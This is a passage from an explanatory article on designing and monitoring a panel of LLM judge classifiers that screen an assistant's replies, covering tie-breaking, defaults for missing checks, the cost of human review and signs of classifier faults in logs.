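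This evidence is weaker than it looks because the tie rate only measures how often the other two judges disagree, which would be the same if the removed judge had answered at random. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors disagree on 32% of questions. A third such classifier breaks those ties correctly 80% of the time, which raises the panel's accuracy to 89.6%. Random answers would break them correctly only half the time and leave the panel at 80%, no better than a single classifier.

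The developer should therefore run the test on labelled replies and count how often the removed judge is right when the other two tie. If the judge is right no more often than the pipeline's default for ties, it adds to the running cost without improving accuracy.

### Setting the defaults

Three classifiers can tie on a yes-or-no question only when one answer is missing. *Autorubric* offers four treatments for a criterion that a judge cannot assess: leave it out of the score, give it zero, give partial credit, or count it as failed. The framework leaves it out by default, which is reasonable for grading an essay but dangerous for the assistant. If no classifier could check a reply for private data, the pipeline would send the reply as long as it passed the other check, so counting the missing check as failed is the safer default.

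If one of the three classifiers goes down and ties count as flags, a check passes only when both remaining classifiers clear it. The pipeline would then send 41% of safe replies instead of 80%, so it should retry the missing classifier or call a substitute before falling back on that default. The developer can test this before launch by switching off one classifier and feeding the pipeline unreadable answers.

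The 946 disputed replies need a default too.

| Treatment | False approvals | False refusals | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send them | 47 | 1,873 | 0 |
| Block them | 34 | 2,807 | 0 |
| Review them, with no mistakes | 34 | 1,873 | 946 |
| Review them, with 5% mistakes | 35 | 1,920 | 946 |

Blocking the disputed replies prevents about 12 false approvals and causes 934 more false refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a false approval is more than about 76 times as bad as a false refusal. A developer can estimate this threshold by dividing the number of safe disputed replies by the number of unsafe ones in a labelled set, without knowing the classifiers' competence. With only 12 unsafe replies, the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 150.

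Human reviewers have to check about 77 replies for each false approval they prevent. Review is better than sending the reply if a false approval is worse than 77 reviews, and better than blocking it if a false refusal is worse than one review. But few users will wait for a reviewer during a chat, and a service that handles a million replies a day would need almost 95,000 reviews. Review suits slower products, such as an assistant that drafts emails. In a live chat, another classifier can replace the reviewer, as long as its errors differ from the panel's.

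### Testing again and watching for trouble

A change that raises average accuracy can still make some correct answers wrong. When *Autorubric* added five graded examples to the chemistry prompt, accuracy on 819 judgments rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The change corrected 54 answers but introduced 32 new errors. A safety team should read the new errors, because a few false approvals among them may matter more than many corrected refusals.

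The same change can also have opposite effects on different models. In another of the framework's experiments, removing the graded examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each setting ran only once, so some of the variation may be chance. Still, a developer who replaces one model on the panel can't assume the old prompt will suit the new model.

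Replies also change when the pipeline doesn't, because users find new things to ask, so a test before launch is not enough. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), on language models in finance, recommends combining judge models with other checks, including expert review and monitoring throughout a system's life. Some monitoring needs no labels, such as counting disputed replies. If the worked example described a normal day and only chance affected the count, it would fall between about 890 and 1,000 on 19 days out of 20. A count of 700 would mean that the replies or the classifiers had changed, even if the share of blocked replies looked normal.

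The following signs are worth checking for in the logs and the labelled samples.

| Sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The procedures disagree less often, but false approvals rise | The classifiers share more errors, which lowers the effective number of votes, or each one's answers to P and Q have become linked |
| The procedures disagree more often | One classifier has become stricter or more lenient on one check, or users are asking for something new |
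| Unanimous votes are often wrong | All the classifiers have the same blind spot, and another similar model won't fix it |
| One classifier casts most of the lone flags | It is too strict, or the other two miss a kind of violation |
| One classifier never flags anything | Its prompt is too lenient, or the pipeline records its unreadable answers as "no violation" |
| Most flags are false | The question is too broad, as some were at MagicSchool |
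| Every sub-judgment is right, but the verdict is wrong | The decision rule contains a mistake or lacks a question |
| The verdict is right, but a sub-judgment is wrong | Two errors cancel out, or the pipeline blocks for the wrong reason |
| The asked verdict is "send", but the derived verdict is "block" | The classifier reads a long list of rules too leniently |
| The asked verdict is "block", but the derived verdict is "send" | The reply has a fault that no question covers |
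| Answers change when the wording or language of a reply changes | The question is vague, or the classifier responds to style |
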